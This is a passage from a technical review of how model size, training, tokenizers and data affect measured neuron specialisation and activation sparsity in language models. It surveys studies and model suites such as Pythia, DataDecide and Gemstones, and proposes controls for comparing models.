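2. Report how many neurons never fire and how many fire in too few documents to score. Do the analysis with and without them.
3. Draw many random pools of equal size from every model, for example 1,000 pools of 2,000 neurons. Take equal numbers from each quarter of the network, then repeat with layers matched by index.
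4. For entropy, draw the same number of firings for every neuron, such as 200, each from a different document and with equal amounts of text per domain.
5. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search at every model size, including the choice of layer. Shuffle whole documents, because shuffling single tokens would break up runs of related text and make the null baseline too low.
6. Repeat the search on an untrained copy of each model, and on as many random mixtures as there are neurons in the pool.
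7. Report the whole distribution of scores at each size, and plot the best score against pool size.

Shuffled labels and untrained copies test for different problems. If the held-out scoring works, shuffled labels should give chance performance at every size, and a rise with size would point to a leak in the procedure. Shuffling destroys incidental correlations, so it can't show how much they contribute. Untrained copies keep the correlations that come from the text and the architecture, such as the tendency of a neuron with random weights to respond to French spellings.

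Percentiles are a simpler alternative to pools when researchers have scores for every neuron. The 99.9th percentile is roughly the 12th-best neuron in Pythia 70M and the 524th-best in Pythia 6.9B, and having more neurons doesn't raise it. Like equal pools, it will miss a single dedicated neuron.

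## Training experiments that change width, depth or training tokens

Equal pools and percentiles correct for the number of neurons in a model, but not for how its developers built and trained it. To separate those influences, researchers must train new models that differ in only one respect, such as depth or the amount of training text. Few such experiments measure specialisation directly, and most instead measure activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are inactive, or contribute almost nothing, on a given token.

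### How firing less often changes other scores

A neuron that fires less often scores differently on most measures of specialisation, even if it detects the same thing. Suppose the input to a neuron's activation function is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 on French text and 0 on other text. The neuron fires when this input exceeds a threshold, which training can raise by making the neuron's bias more negative. The table gives the selectivity index and entropy of its firing rates. With two domains, the highest possible entropy is 0.69 nats.

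| Threshold | Fires on French | Fires on other text | Selectivity index | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The neuron reads the same direction in the residual stream in both rows, but looks far more selective with the higher threshold. The improvement is partly real, because the neuron's firing is now stronger evidence of French, but it also misses 84% of French tokens. If larger models have sparser activations, their neurons could get better selectivity and entropy scores from sparsity alone.

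A neuron can also fire rarely without being specialised, since the few tokens that activate it may have nothing in common. Voita and colleagues found that the OPT layers with the most dead neurons were also those where live neurons fired most rarely. Many of those live neurons detected particular tokens, so a single sparsity figure for such a layer combines dead neurons with some of the most specialised ones.

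### Varying depth and MLP width separately

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) trained versions of T5, a language model with ReLU neurons. At the start of training, about half of the neurons are active on each token, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. By the end, an average of 2.7% were active in the base model. In the first layer of a trained T5, 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, but every one fired on at least some tokens, so dead neurons don't explain the low activity.

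They then changed either the number of layers or the MLP width and kept the rest of the configuration fixed. Deeper models were sparser. In many middle layers of the 32-layer model, fewer than 1% of neurons were active, and no layer of the shallower models was that sparse. Models with wider MLPs also had a smaller share of active neurons, but the number of active neurons was larger.

The larger number of neurons active per token suggests that extra width does more than split broad neurons into narrow ones. If each neuron in a small network were replaced by several narrower ones that fire on different tokens, the number active on any one token would stay about the same.

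To find out what causes sparsity, Li and colleagues trained ViT, an image model, on data with less and less structure. When they used random labels or replaced the images with random pixels, in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. When they combined random pixels with random labels and never repeated an example, roughly 10% to 20% of neurons in the middle layers were active, still far below the 50% before training. They suspect that training itself produces sparsity. They prove for a simplified network that, at random initialisation, gradient descent tends to lower any positive activation, whatever the labels are.

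In these controls, a network trained on random pixels is still sparse, even though the pixels contain no objects to detect. This is a serious problem for treating sparsity as evidence of specialisation. Li and colleagues ran the controls on ViT, not on the T5 models of different depths and widths, so we don't know whether the effect of size would also appear with random data.

### Scaling the whole model

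Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, trained language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using ReLU in one set and SiLU in the other. Since SiLU activations are almost never exactly zero, they needed a measure that works for both functions:

1. For each token, calculate the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the layer's output.
2. Skip every neuron whose vector is shorter than a threshold, and choose each layer's threshold so that skipping causes the same relative error in every layer.
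3. Increase this error until perplexity on held-out text has risen by 1%. The share of neurons still in use is the activation ratio.

In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, the activation ratio was 61% lower than the share of neurons with nonzero activations, so most of those neurons barely mattered on any given token.

The effect of more training text depended on the activation function. With D as the number of training tokens, the curves that fitted best were

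ReLU: A(D) = A_0 + exp(b − cD^α)

SiLU: A(D) = A_0 − c/D^α

With more training data, the activation ratio falls towards a limit A_0 in ReLU models, making them sparser, and rises towards a limit A_0 in SiLU models, making them less sparse.

The limit hardly depended on model size. For ReLU models it rose from 6.1% in the smallest to 7.8% in the one with 1.2 billion parameters, and for SiLU models it fell from 40.9% to 38.2%. Luo and colleagues also trained a ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters on almost 800 billion tokens, and its limit was 6.5%.

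They found that the distribution of firing rates was similar at all sizes, except in the first and last layers, and that most individual tokens activated a similar share of neurons. From this, they assume that neurons specialise in a similar way at every size. The data don't establish this, because two networks could have identical firing rates even if one has separate neurons for French and football and the other has neurons that respond to both.

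These results may not conflict with those from T5, because the two studies scaled their models differently. Li and colleagues widened the MLPs but not the residual stream, which increased the number of neurons per residual dimension. Luo and colleagues kept this number at 2.5 in all their models. They also kept the width-depth ratio (residual stream width divided by number of layers) between 48 and 56. Sparsity may therefore depend more on a model's proportions than on its size.

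Luo and colleagues trained ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters at nine different width-depth ratios. The activation ratio rose linearly with the width-depth ratio up to about 114, then levelled off at around 8%. Deeper, narrower models were therefore sparser at the same size, which is consistent with the T5 result. However, extremely narrow models performed clearly worse.

### Why public models seem to become sparser

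Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, surveyed the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each token, they kept the largest activations in a layer that together made up a fraction p of the total absolute activation, and set the rest to zero. They lowered p until the model retained only 99% of its original accuracy on a set of tasks. The share of activations set to zero at that point, which they call critical sparsity, tended to rise with model size.

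Much of the disagreement with Luo and colleagues could come from using critical sparsity, which depends on how well a model tolerates missing activations as well as on how its activations are distributed. Suppose absolute activations follow the same exponential distribution in a small and a large model. If the small model needs 80% of its total activation to stay accurate, researchers can set 56% of its neurons to zero. If the large model needs only 60%, they can set 75% to zero. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models needed a smaller fraction of their total activation.

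Accuracy is also a looser criterion than perplexity for some tasks. When Luo and colleagues let perplexity rise by 10% instead of 1%, average scores on commonsense tasks fell by only 0.45 points from 54.78, which would still meet a criterion of retaining 99% of accuracy. Average scores on reading comprehension fell by 3.64 points from 41.87, too much to meet that criterion. Critical sparsity also varied between tasks in the survey.

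The activation function accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. The surveyed models use SiLU or GeLU, and in Luo and colleagues' SiLU models the activation ratio did fall slightly with size. It tended to rise slightly only in their ReLU models.

Public model families also change shape with size. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute departures from the trend, especially in Qwen2.5, to uneven growth in width and depth. Pythia's width-depth ratio also changes, from about 85 in the 70-million-parameter model to 128 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one. If Pythia's GeLU neurons behaved like those in the small ReLU models, this change in shape would make the larger model less sparse, but nobody has tested this.

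Training also affects how much sparsity a model tolerates. Among the larger Gemma 3 models, instruction-tuned versions tolerated more sparsity than the originals. LLaDA 8B, which has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B but generates text by filling in masked tokens, tolerated slightly more than Llama.

Comparisons of unrelated models are even harder to interpret. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 82% of neurons are inactive in a model with 162 million parameters and 93% in one with 8 billion. Both models use a squared ReLU, but the smaller is a standard transformer, while the larger also contains Mamba layers, which process text differently. The difference in sparsity could come from either the size or the architecture.

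### Tokens per parameter

*Pythia* (2023) trained all its models on the same data in the same order, but the smallest model had about 4,300 training tokens per parameter and the 12-billion-parameter model had only 25.

The table shows how much the activation ratios of the 0.1- and 1.2-billion-parameter models can change with the amount of training, as calculated from Luo and colleagues' fitted curves.

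| Amount of training | ReLU, 0.1B | ReLU, 1.2B | SiLU, 0.1B | SiLU, 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens each | 6.7% | 9.2% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| 100 tokens per parameter | 7.9% | 9.0% | 37.5% | 37.7% |
| Limit with unlimited data | 6.1% | 7.8% | 40.9% | 38.2% |

With SiLU, the larger model is sparser after an equal number of tokens, but the difference disappears at an equal number of tokens per parameter. With ReLU, the larger model is less sparse in every row, but the gap is about twice as large in the first row as in the second. These differences are small and come from fitted curves instead of direct measurements, but they show that the choice of comparison can create or remove a trend with size.

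An activation ratio that changes quickly as tokens per parameter increase may still be far from its limit. Luo and colleagues take the faster change in smaller models as evidence that these models approach their limits sooner, but at 100 tokens per parameter, their curves put the smaller ReLU model 1.7 points above its limit and the larger one 1.2 points above.

They suggest that larger models need more training because their neurons can be divided among functions in vastly more ways. This explanation is weak, since gradient descent doesn't search through the possible divisions one by one.

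Specialisation can also change greatly during training in a model of fixed size. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) found 229 neurons in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that distinguished German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most reached this level around the tenth saved checkpoint and fell below it by the fifteenth, and switching them off had hardly any effect on the loss. Counting German neurons at the tenth checkpoint would therefore suggest a far more specialised model than counting them later.

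The most important German neuron already had an F1 of 0.90 at checkpoint 13, but fixing its activation at its average for English raised the loss on German by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20. By checkpoint 100 the increase was over 10%. Quirke and colleagues traced part of this change to neurons in later layers, which had learned common German phrases early and only gradually came to depend on the German neuron.

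The ablation effect of one neuron grew more than 25-fold through training alone. That is close to the 40-fold difference in effect between the French neurons in Pythia 70M and 6.9B. The smaller model was trained on about 100 times as many tokens per parameter. If a model's reliance on such neurons depends on tokens per parameter and not just on the total number of tokens, unequal training could also explain part of the French result.

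Small models may also lose features that large ones keep. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tests Pythia models on sequences that follow only n-gram statistics, the frequencies of short runs of tokens. Language models learn these statistics early. Later in training, the smaller models seem to get worse at predicting such sequences, while the larger ones retain more of what they learned. Two models of different sizes may therefore be at different stages of development after the same number of training tokens.

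### What to hold equal

Researchers can match models of different sizes in several reasonable ways, which suit different questions. The table shows the results of each for the smallest and largest Pythia models.

| Hold equal | 70M model | 12B model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | How do size and the same text together shape the neurons? |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.75 billion | 300 billion | Does size matter when training grows in proportion to it? |
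| Loss | 300 billion | An early checkpoint | Is the larger of two equally good models more specialised? |

Training models of different sizes on the same number of tokens suits someone who has a fixed collection of text and wants to know what a larger model would do with it. But a difference between the models could come from their size or from the larger model having had too little training.

Matching by tokens per parameter is closer to how developers plan training runs when they increase data along with model size. In Pythia, this means using the small model after less than 1% of its training, which may well fall within the early burst of German neurons. The learning rate is also still warming up at that point, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. A fairer test would train the small model from scratch for 1.75 billion tokens. Training the large model to 4,300 tokens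 per parameter instead would take about 51 trillion tokens.

Matching models by loss removes differences in overall ability, but neurons can keep changing after the loss has almost levelled off. Luo and colleagues found that activation ratios converged much more slowly than the loss. Two models with the same loss may also have different strengths. For example, one may predict common words better and the other rare facts.

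Researchers can avoid choosing among the three quantities by measuring specialisation at many checkpoints and plotting it against each one. If the larger model is more specialised in every plot, the result doesn't depend on which quantity is used to match the models. If the plots differ, researchers can at least see which comparison produces the trend.

### Learning rates that keep different widths comparable

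Changing only a network's width can also change how much its neurons learn. Under the standard way of setting initial weights and learning rates, the features of an extremely wide network barely move from their random starting point. Its neurons would then look unspecialised mainly because training had barely changed them, rather than because of their number. Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width so that features change by a similar amount at each width. Luo and colleagues used it for all their models.

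Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image and language models of many widths with µP. Sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves, made nearly the same predictions on individual examples and had similar distributions of inputs to their neurons. The width needed ranged from about 128 channels for a simple image dataset to about 4,000 residual dimensions for one pass through a collection of Wikipedia articles. Networks trained with the standard parameterisation did not show the same agreement across widths.

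In the theory behind µP, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution that no longer depends on width as the width approaches infinity. This suggests a useful null hypothesis, that doubling the width would double the number of specialised neurons and leave their share unchanged. The best score would still rise, but only because there are more draws. The number of matches counted by Dravid and colleagues grows more slowly than this, but their models also differ in depth, tokens per parameter and learning rate.

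Vyas and colleagues' measurements don't test that prediction directly. They compared feature kernels, which measure how similarly a layer responds to two inputs by averaging the product of their activations over all neurons. Rotating the activations leaves this average unchanged but can turn neurons that respond to one feature into neurons that respond to several, so similar kernels don't guarantee similar specialisation. The distribution of inputs to neurons is more closely related to specialisation, but it doesn't show which inputs go with which features.

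On harder tasks, including language modelling, networks of different widths also stopped agreeing later in training, and narrow networks diverged sooner. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks didn't eliminate their difference from a single wide network, so random variation between training runs can't fully explain it. A small and a large language model may therefore learn similar features at first and different ones later, even with well-chosen learning rates.

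### Neuron count, initial bias and chance in toy models

In toy models, researchers can change the number of neurons while keeping the features the same. Jermyn and colleagues did this with networks that had to recover the features from a mixture with fewer dimensions, usually 64. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising with width, but their share of all neurons did not.

The starting value of the biases also had a large effect, so the number of neurons alone doesn't determine how many become monosemantic. When Jermyn and colleagues started the biases around −1 instead of 0, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried. Even with fewer neurons than features, a large fraction of the neurons became monosemantic, which did not happen when the biases started around 0. The change left the loss the same or slightly worse in these narrower networks, and slightly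 improved it in networks with more neurons than features.

A more negative bias has the same effect as the higher threshold in the French example, so part of the increase may come from cutting off weak responses to other features. But the initial bias also changed what the networks learned, since networks with many monosemantic neurons solved the task in visibly different ways from those with many mixed neurons.

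Even the cleanest networks retained a group of mixed neurons, which had positive biases and responded to many features. The size of this group depended on the width of the input. There were 33 mixed neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. If transformers behaved similarly, doubling the width of the residual stream would double the number of mixed neurons, whatever the MLP width. There is no direct evidence that they do, but the possibility is a reason to vary the two widths separately.

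*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) studies the incidental polysemanticity mentioned in the first section. An earlier account of this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often features will share a neuron by chance. Suppose there are n features and m neurons, and each feature starts out most closely aligned with a random neuron. Any two features then share a neuron with probability 1/m, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

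n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features collide on the same neuron. With 4,000 neurons, about 125 pairs collide, and avoiding collisions almost entirely requires well over 500,000 neurons. In the toy experiments, a constant fraction of collisions led to polysemantic neurons.

Adding neurons reduces the share affected by collisions only if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons. If both grow tenfold, the expected number of collisions also grows about tenfold, so the share of neurons affected stays the same. Larger language models presumably represent more features, so this mechanism gives no strong reason to expect cleaner neurons in them.

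### Why larger models retain rare tasks

Extra neurons might instead let a model learn things that a smaller one would keep forgetting. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a larger model may have a lower loss. The difference in loss is "learnable via data scaling" if the smaller model could catch up with more data, and "learnable via model scaling" if it would fall short even with unlimited data. Comparing Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens can't separate these cases.

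In their theoretical model, a network performs several regression tasks, each of which needs several features. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. The best network with N dimensions keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the j-th feature of each reduces that task's error in proportion to 1/j². Weighted by each task's share of the data, the first five features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the first feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network therefore uses its first four dimensions for the common task and a fifth, if it has one, for the rare task. A network with only four dimensions doesn't learn the rare task, even though it could if trained on that task alone.

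Width also affects whether a network retains what it learns about a rare task until the next example of that task. A narrow network hasn't fully learned the common tasks, so they still produce large updates, which overwrite what it has just learned about the rare task. A wider network has less left to learn about the common tasks, so their updates are smaller.

To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for several steps and then gave the network many examples of it at once, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned a little each time and lost it before the next batch, while wide ones built on what they had retained. More training probably would not have helped the narrow networks, since training for up to ten times as long did not lower the loss further in a related experiment with the same tasks.

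The researchers then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. All but the smallest had 16 layers, so the models differed mainly in width. The researchers added artificial tasks to the text, such as comparing two tokens according to a fixed but arbitrary order. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks and could solve examples that weren't in the training data, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

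Spacing also mattered here. The models learned the comparison task less well when examples came in larger, less frequent groups, even though the overall frequency of examples was the same.

Huang and colleagues also used cosine similarity to measure how closely updates from ordinary text aligned with updates from the comparison task, in the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on that task. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly 0 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Part of the fall may be geometric, because unrelated directions tend to be closer to right angles in a larger space. But a cosine near zero fits their explanation that ordinary text interferes less with rare tasks in large models.

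These experiments support the idea that larger models have room for rarer features, as the quantization model and the capacity-allocation model both predict, but they don't show that each of those features gets its own neuron. To detect the learned order, Huang and colleagues searched for a direction in the residual stream, and that direction could depend on many MLP neurons. Sparse probes on the same OLMo models would show how many neurons each task uses, and the researchers could compare that number with the task's exact, known frequency in training.

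## Tokenizers, training data and the model suites that control them

Two models with the same width, depth and number of training tokens can get different specialisation scores because they split text into tokens differently or were trained on different text. Most comparisons between model families include both differences. To separate their effects from the effect of size, researchers need model suites, which are sets of models trained by one recipe with only a few factors varied.

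### How a tokenizer changes a score

Most scores are based on token counts, so they depend on how many tokens a word becomes. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 French words and 1,000 English ones. A neuron fires only on the last token of 300 of the French words and 30 of the English ones. One tokenizer keeps every word whole, while another, built mostly from English text, splits each French word into three tokens.

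| | French words kept whole | French words split in three |
|---|---|---|
| French share of all tokens | 50% | 75% |
| Firing rate on French | 30% | 10% |
| Firing rate on English | 3% | 3% |
| Selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.30 | 0.54 |

The neuron detects the same words in both columns but looks much less specialised in the second. If it fired on all three pieces of each French word, its firing rate would stay at 30% and its index at 0.82. The tokenizer's effect therefore depends on how many pieces of each word the neuron fires on, so no single correction factor can undo it. It is better to measure the share of words in which the neuron fires at least once or, in languages that don't put spaces between words, the share of fixed stretches of text.

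The rise in French's share of tokens from half to three quarters also affects mean ablation, which depends on the make-up of the reference text. Changes in token share also affect Dravid and colleagues' measure of domain preference, which divides a domain's share of top activations by its share of tokens. If code accounts for 30% of top activations, the result is 3 when code makes up 10% of tokens, but 1.5 when a tokenizer splits code more finely and it makes up 20%. Their trend within Pythia is unaffected because all Pythia models use the same tokenizer, but the values for Pythia and Qwen2.5 are not directly comparable.

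Ablation results need a similar adjustment, because loss is an average over tokens. If removing a neuron from each of two models raises the loss on French by 0.10 nats per token, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average two, the loss per byte rises twice as much in the second model.

Model size depends partly on the tokenizer, because a model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. The Pythia models store separate input and output vectors for each token. These vectors account for almost three quarters of the parameters in the smallest model, which has 70 million, but only about 4% in the largest. *Pythia* recommends measuring size by the remaining parameters for most analyses. By that measure, the largest model is about 600 times the size of the smallest, instead of 170 times. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the smallest model would have about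 280 million parameters but the same number of neurons.

### Neurons that join word pieces

A tokenizer also determines which words neurons must combine from several tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer always splits "we'll" before the apostrophe, whereas BLOOM's can keep it whole. Some tokenizers split long numbers into groups of three digits and others into single digits, so a neuron for "133" may detect one token in one model and combine three in another.

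Counts of narrow neurons are particularly sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. The token detectors that Voita and colleagues counted in OPT each respond to between one and five tokens. A neuron that responds to the forms of "school" would count as a token detector if each form were one token, but might not if the tokenizer split them into pieces that also occur in other words.

The same tokenizer could also affect small and large models differently. The most common words it splits are the same at every model size, so a small model may already have neurons that join the pieces of most of them. If a larger model adds few more of these neurons, they will make up a smaller share of its total.

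### Fourteen models that differ in their tokenizers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture to isolate the effects of tokenizers. Each model has about 1 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. The tokenizers come from existing models, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The smallest vocabulary has 259 entries, mostly single bytes, and the largest have more than 250,000.

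The models also start from the same weights as far as possible. Altıntaş and colleagues merged all the vocabularies into one list and gave each entry a starting vector, so a token that appears in two tokenizers starts with the same vector in both models.

The researchers trained each model on about 100 billion tokens rather than on equal amounts of text. That is 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer, 278 for the tokenizer of a model called Comma and 471 for Gemma 2's. The model with Gemma 2's tokenizer therefore learned from about 1.7 times as much text as the one with Comma's. Equal amounts of text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which the researchers considered a worse problem. They also trained four models on equal text as a check.

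Altıntaş and colleagues studied how well the models handle misspellings, unusual characters and similar changes, not how specialised their neurons are. But researchers could run the same sparse probes or entropy scores on all 14 models. If the share of specialised neurons ranged from 2% to 4% among them, a difference of that size between a small Llama model and a large Qwen model would not be evidence that size affects specialisation. Comparing the byte-level model with the Gemma 2 version would also show how much early layers change when nearly every word has to be assembled from several tokens.

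TokSuite can't show which property of a tokenizer matters, because vocabulary size, splitting rules and language coverage all vary at once. Each tokenizer has only one main run, so chance differences between runs also contribute to the spread. Because all 14 models are the same size, they don't show whether tokenizers matter more in small models than in large ones.

### Aligning two tokenizers by bytes

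Matching neurons between two models requires activations at the same positions in the text, even when the models' tokenizers split it differently. Dravid and colleagues align the tokens using the bytes that encode the text. Each token covers a continuous stretch of bytes, so the procedure marks where tokens end in each model and keeps only the boundaries that both share. It then averages each neuron's activation over the tokens between those boundaries. Bytes work better than characters because some tokenizers split a single Chinese character or emoji into several tokens.

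If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other splits it into "unh" and "appiness", the whole word becomes one span because the two splits share no boundary inside it. Each model then has one value for the word, the average of its activations on the two tokens.

Averaging activations over the tokens in a span weakens a neuron's response to words that the model's tokenizer splits. Suppose two models each have a neuron that detects university names and activates at 6 on the last token of each name. The first tokenizer keeps all the names whole, so the first neuron always averages 6. The second splits a third of them into two tokens and another third into three, so the second neuron averages 6, 3 or 2, depending on the name. If names make up 1% of spans, the correlation between the two neurons is 0.91, although they detect the same thing. At that level, a clean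 detector would probably still be matched with its counterpart, but a noisier one could be matched with a different neuron. Taking the highest activation in each span instead of the average would restore a perfect correlation in this example.

Averaging also loses the order of activations within a span. If a tokenizer splits "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard", one neuron may respond to any "Har" token and another only to "vard" after "Har". Both can have the same average activation on "Harvard", so distinguishing them requires testing other words, such as "Harbour".

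These losses can't easily explain why the number of matches grows with model size, because each family uses the same tokenizer at every size. They could still distort the rate of growth. Averaging is most likely to hide matches between neurons that join word pieces. If those neurons make up a larger share of small models, the procedure will miss relatively more matches there and make the growth look faster than it is. A simple check would be to repeat the matching using only spans that are a single token in both models. Another would be to match GPT-2 with OPT, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer and so needs no averaging.

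### How training data changes the neurons

A model trained on more code benefits more from neurons specialised for code, whatever its size. Dravid and colleagues' theory of competing features implies that the number of neurons a network needs before it isolates a feature is inversely proportional to the feature's importance. If importance is proportional to frequency, quadrupling the amount of code helps a network isolate a given code feature as much as quadrupling its neurons would. The theory is speculative and gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a modest difference in data could look like a large difference in size.

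Frequency may also matter more in larger models. *Pythia* tested multiplication with 16 worked examples in the prompt. The accuracy gap between problems with common numbers and those with rare numbers was 3 points in the 160-million-parameter model and 67 points in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, where it widened during training. These figures measure accuracy rather than neuron behaviour, but they suggest that a data mixture's effect at one model size may not hold at another.

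In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) provide the best existing models for studying data and size together. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes, with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. One recipe is Dolma 1.7, a large public text collection, and others are Dolma without code, without mathematics and code, or without Reddit posts. Three more mix Dolma with a filtered web collection in different proportions.

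The study mainly tested whether small models can predict which data will be best for a larger one. The ranking of recipes at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two recipes at 1 billion about 80% of the time. The study did not examine neurons, but one could use its models to count neurons specialised for Python at each size, with and without code in the training data. One could then compare the effect of removing code with the effect of increasing model size.

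Removing code from the training data also slightly increases the amount of other text, because the total number of tokens stays the same. If code made up a tenth of the text, removing it would raise the share of everything else by a ninth. Ordinary web pages also contain some code, so a model trained on the recipe without code may still have a few code neurons.

### Test text that a model has already learned from

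Researchers usually measure neurons on whatever text is convenient, which may be in one model's training data and not in another's. For example, Dravid and colleagues match neurons from Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 on the Pile, which is Pythia's training data. A model may respond in unusual ways to passages it has memorised. If larger models memorise more, some neurons could look specialised for a topic when they respond to a few documents the model has memorised.

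Pythia offers a good way to test whether memorisation affects neuron specialisation scores. The Pile contains about 334 billion tokens by Pythia's tokenizer, but training used only 300 billion, leaving roughly a tenth unused. EleutherAI released tools that show which text was in each training batch, so researchers can score the same neurons on used and unused passages. If memorisation affects the scores, the gap between the two sets of scores should grow with model size. Researchers would have to remove duplicates first, because an unused passage may have a copy in the text used for training.

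The Pile contains many duplicates, and removing near-duplicate documents reduces it to 207 billion tokens. EleutherAI trained a second version of every Pythia model on this smaller dataset, going through it about one and a half times. The two versions differ only in their training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the data at each of the eight model sizes. Researchers can also compare checkpoints from just before and after the second pass begins to see whether repeated text changes the neurons.

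Nobody outside Alibaba can run such checks on Qwen2.5, because its training text isn't public. For models like this, it is safest to test on text written after their training data were collected.

### What the main suites hold fixed

The table describes four suites that vary size. Each uses one tokenizer throughout.

| | Pythia | PolyPythias | DataDecide | Gemstones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8, from 70M to 12B | 5, from 14M to 410M | 14, from 4M to 1B | 22 shapes, from 50M to 2B |
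| Width and depth | Mostly change together | Partly separate | Width alone changes across seven sizes | Vary separately |
| Data | The Pile, with and without duplicates | The Pile | 25 recipes | Dolma 1.7 |
| Training tokens | 300B each | 300B each | About 100 per parameter | 350B each |
| Runs per size and recipe | 1 | 10 | 3, some incomplete | 1 |
| Checkpoints per run | 154 | 154 | About 30 | About 175 |
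| MLP layers | GeLU | GeLU | Gated | Gated |

Pythia is best suited to studying how larger models use the same text differently, because researchers can compare two sizes after training on exactly the same batches. Width, depth, learning rate and tokens per parameter all change across the full range of sizes, but comparing the models within any of three pairs is much closer to a controlled experiment.

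| Pythia pair | Layers | Residual width | Neurons | Fall in tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 1.4B | 24 and 24 | 1,024 and 2,048 | 98,304 and 196,608 | 3.5-fold |
| 2.8B and 6.9B | 32 and 32 | 2,560 and 4,096 | 327,680 and 524,288 | 2.5-fold |
| 1B and 1.4B | 16 and 24 | 2,048 and 2,048 | 131,072 and 196,608 | 1.4-fold |

The first two pairs differ mainly in width and the third mainly in depth. Learning rates still differ by 25% to 33% within each pair, and the 1.4B model has twice as many attention heads as the 1B one.

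The version of Pythia also matters. In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens and the others used 2 million. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models, but only to a tenth of its peak in the rest. EleutherAI removed both differences when it retrained the suite in 2023, and found that its own results did not change significantly.

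Those results didn't include any neuron scores, and Gurnee and colleagues ran their sparse probes on the first release. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, was therefore the only one of the seven whose learning rate fell to zero. This difference is unlikely to explain a trend across all seven models, but it could affect the result for the largest. Both releases are still available, so repeating the probes on each would show whether it does.

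The Gemstones suite is the best one for separating width from depth. In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained up to five models with different shapes at each smaller size, and a wide, a standard and a deep model at each larger size. The models have 3 to 80 layers and residual streams of 256 to 3,072 dimensions. They use the architecture of Google's Gemma 2B, according to the Hugging Face page for one of them, *Gemstone-256x23*.

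The Gemstones learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up. The Pythia and DataDecide learning rates fall during training, so an early checkpoint from a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run, even after the same number of tokens. Researchers can match Gemstones models by tokens, tokens per parameter or loss without this problem. McLeish and colleagues also released versions in which the learning rate finally decays to zero, starting from various points in the first 100 billion tokens, and another set trained at half the learning rate.

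The Gemstones models always have four neurons per residual dimension, so comparisons between them can't separate the effect of MLP width from that of residual stream width. Some of the widest models also had jumps in loss during training, and the researchers had to go back to earlier checkpoints or adjust the learning rate. An unusual specialisation score in one of those models might come from these training problems rather than the model's shape.

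Other suites vary the amount of training or the dataset. Cerebras-GPT has seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on the Pile with about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers can compare it with Pythia to test whether a trend holds under a different rule for the amount of training, though the two suites use different tokenizers. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* provides models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on several datasets for 50 billion, 300 billion or 1 trillion tokens. The GitHub repository for *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* describes 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web datasets for varying numbers of tokens.

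OPT is most useful for comparison with Pythia. Five of its models each match a Pythia model in number of layers and residual width, and four of those also match in number of attention heads. The two suites differ in data, tokenizer and activation function, and Pythia runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel rather than in sequence. Comparing one OPT model with one Pythia model therefore can't isolate the effect of any single difference, but a trend with size that appears in both suites is unlikely to depend on these differences. OPT's training data and most of its checkpoints aren't public.

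The OLMo 2 models range from 1 to 32 billion parameters and have public training data and checkpoints, but their width and depth change together. Qwen2.5 covers a similar range, but its training data is not public, so it is more useful for confirming a trend in recent models than for explaining one.

### How large a difference has to be

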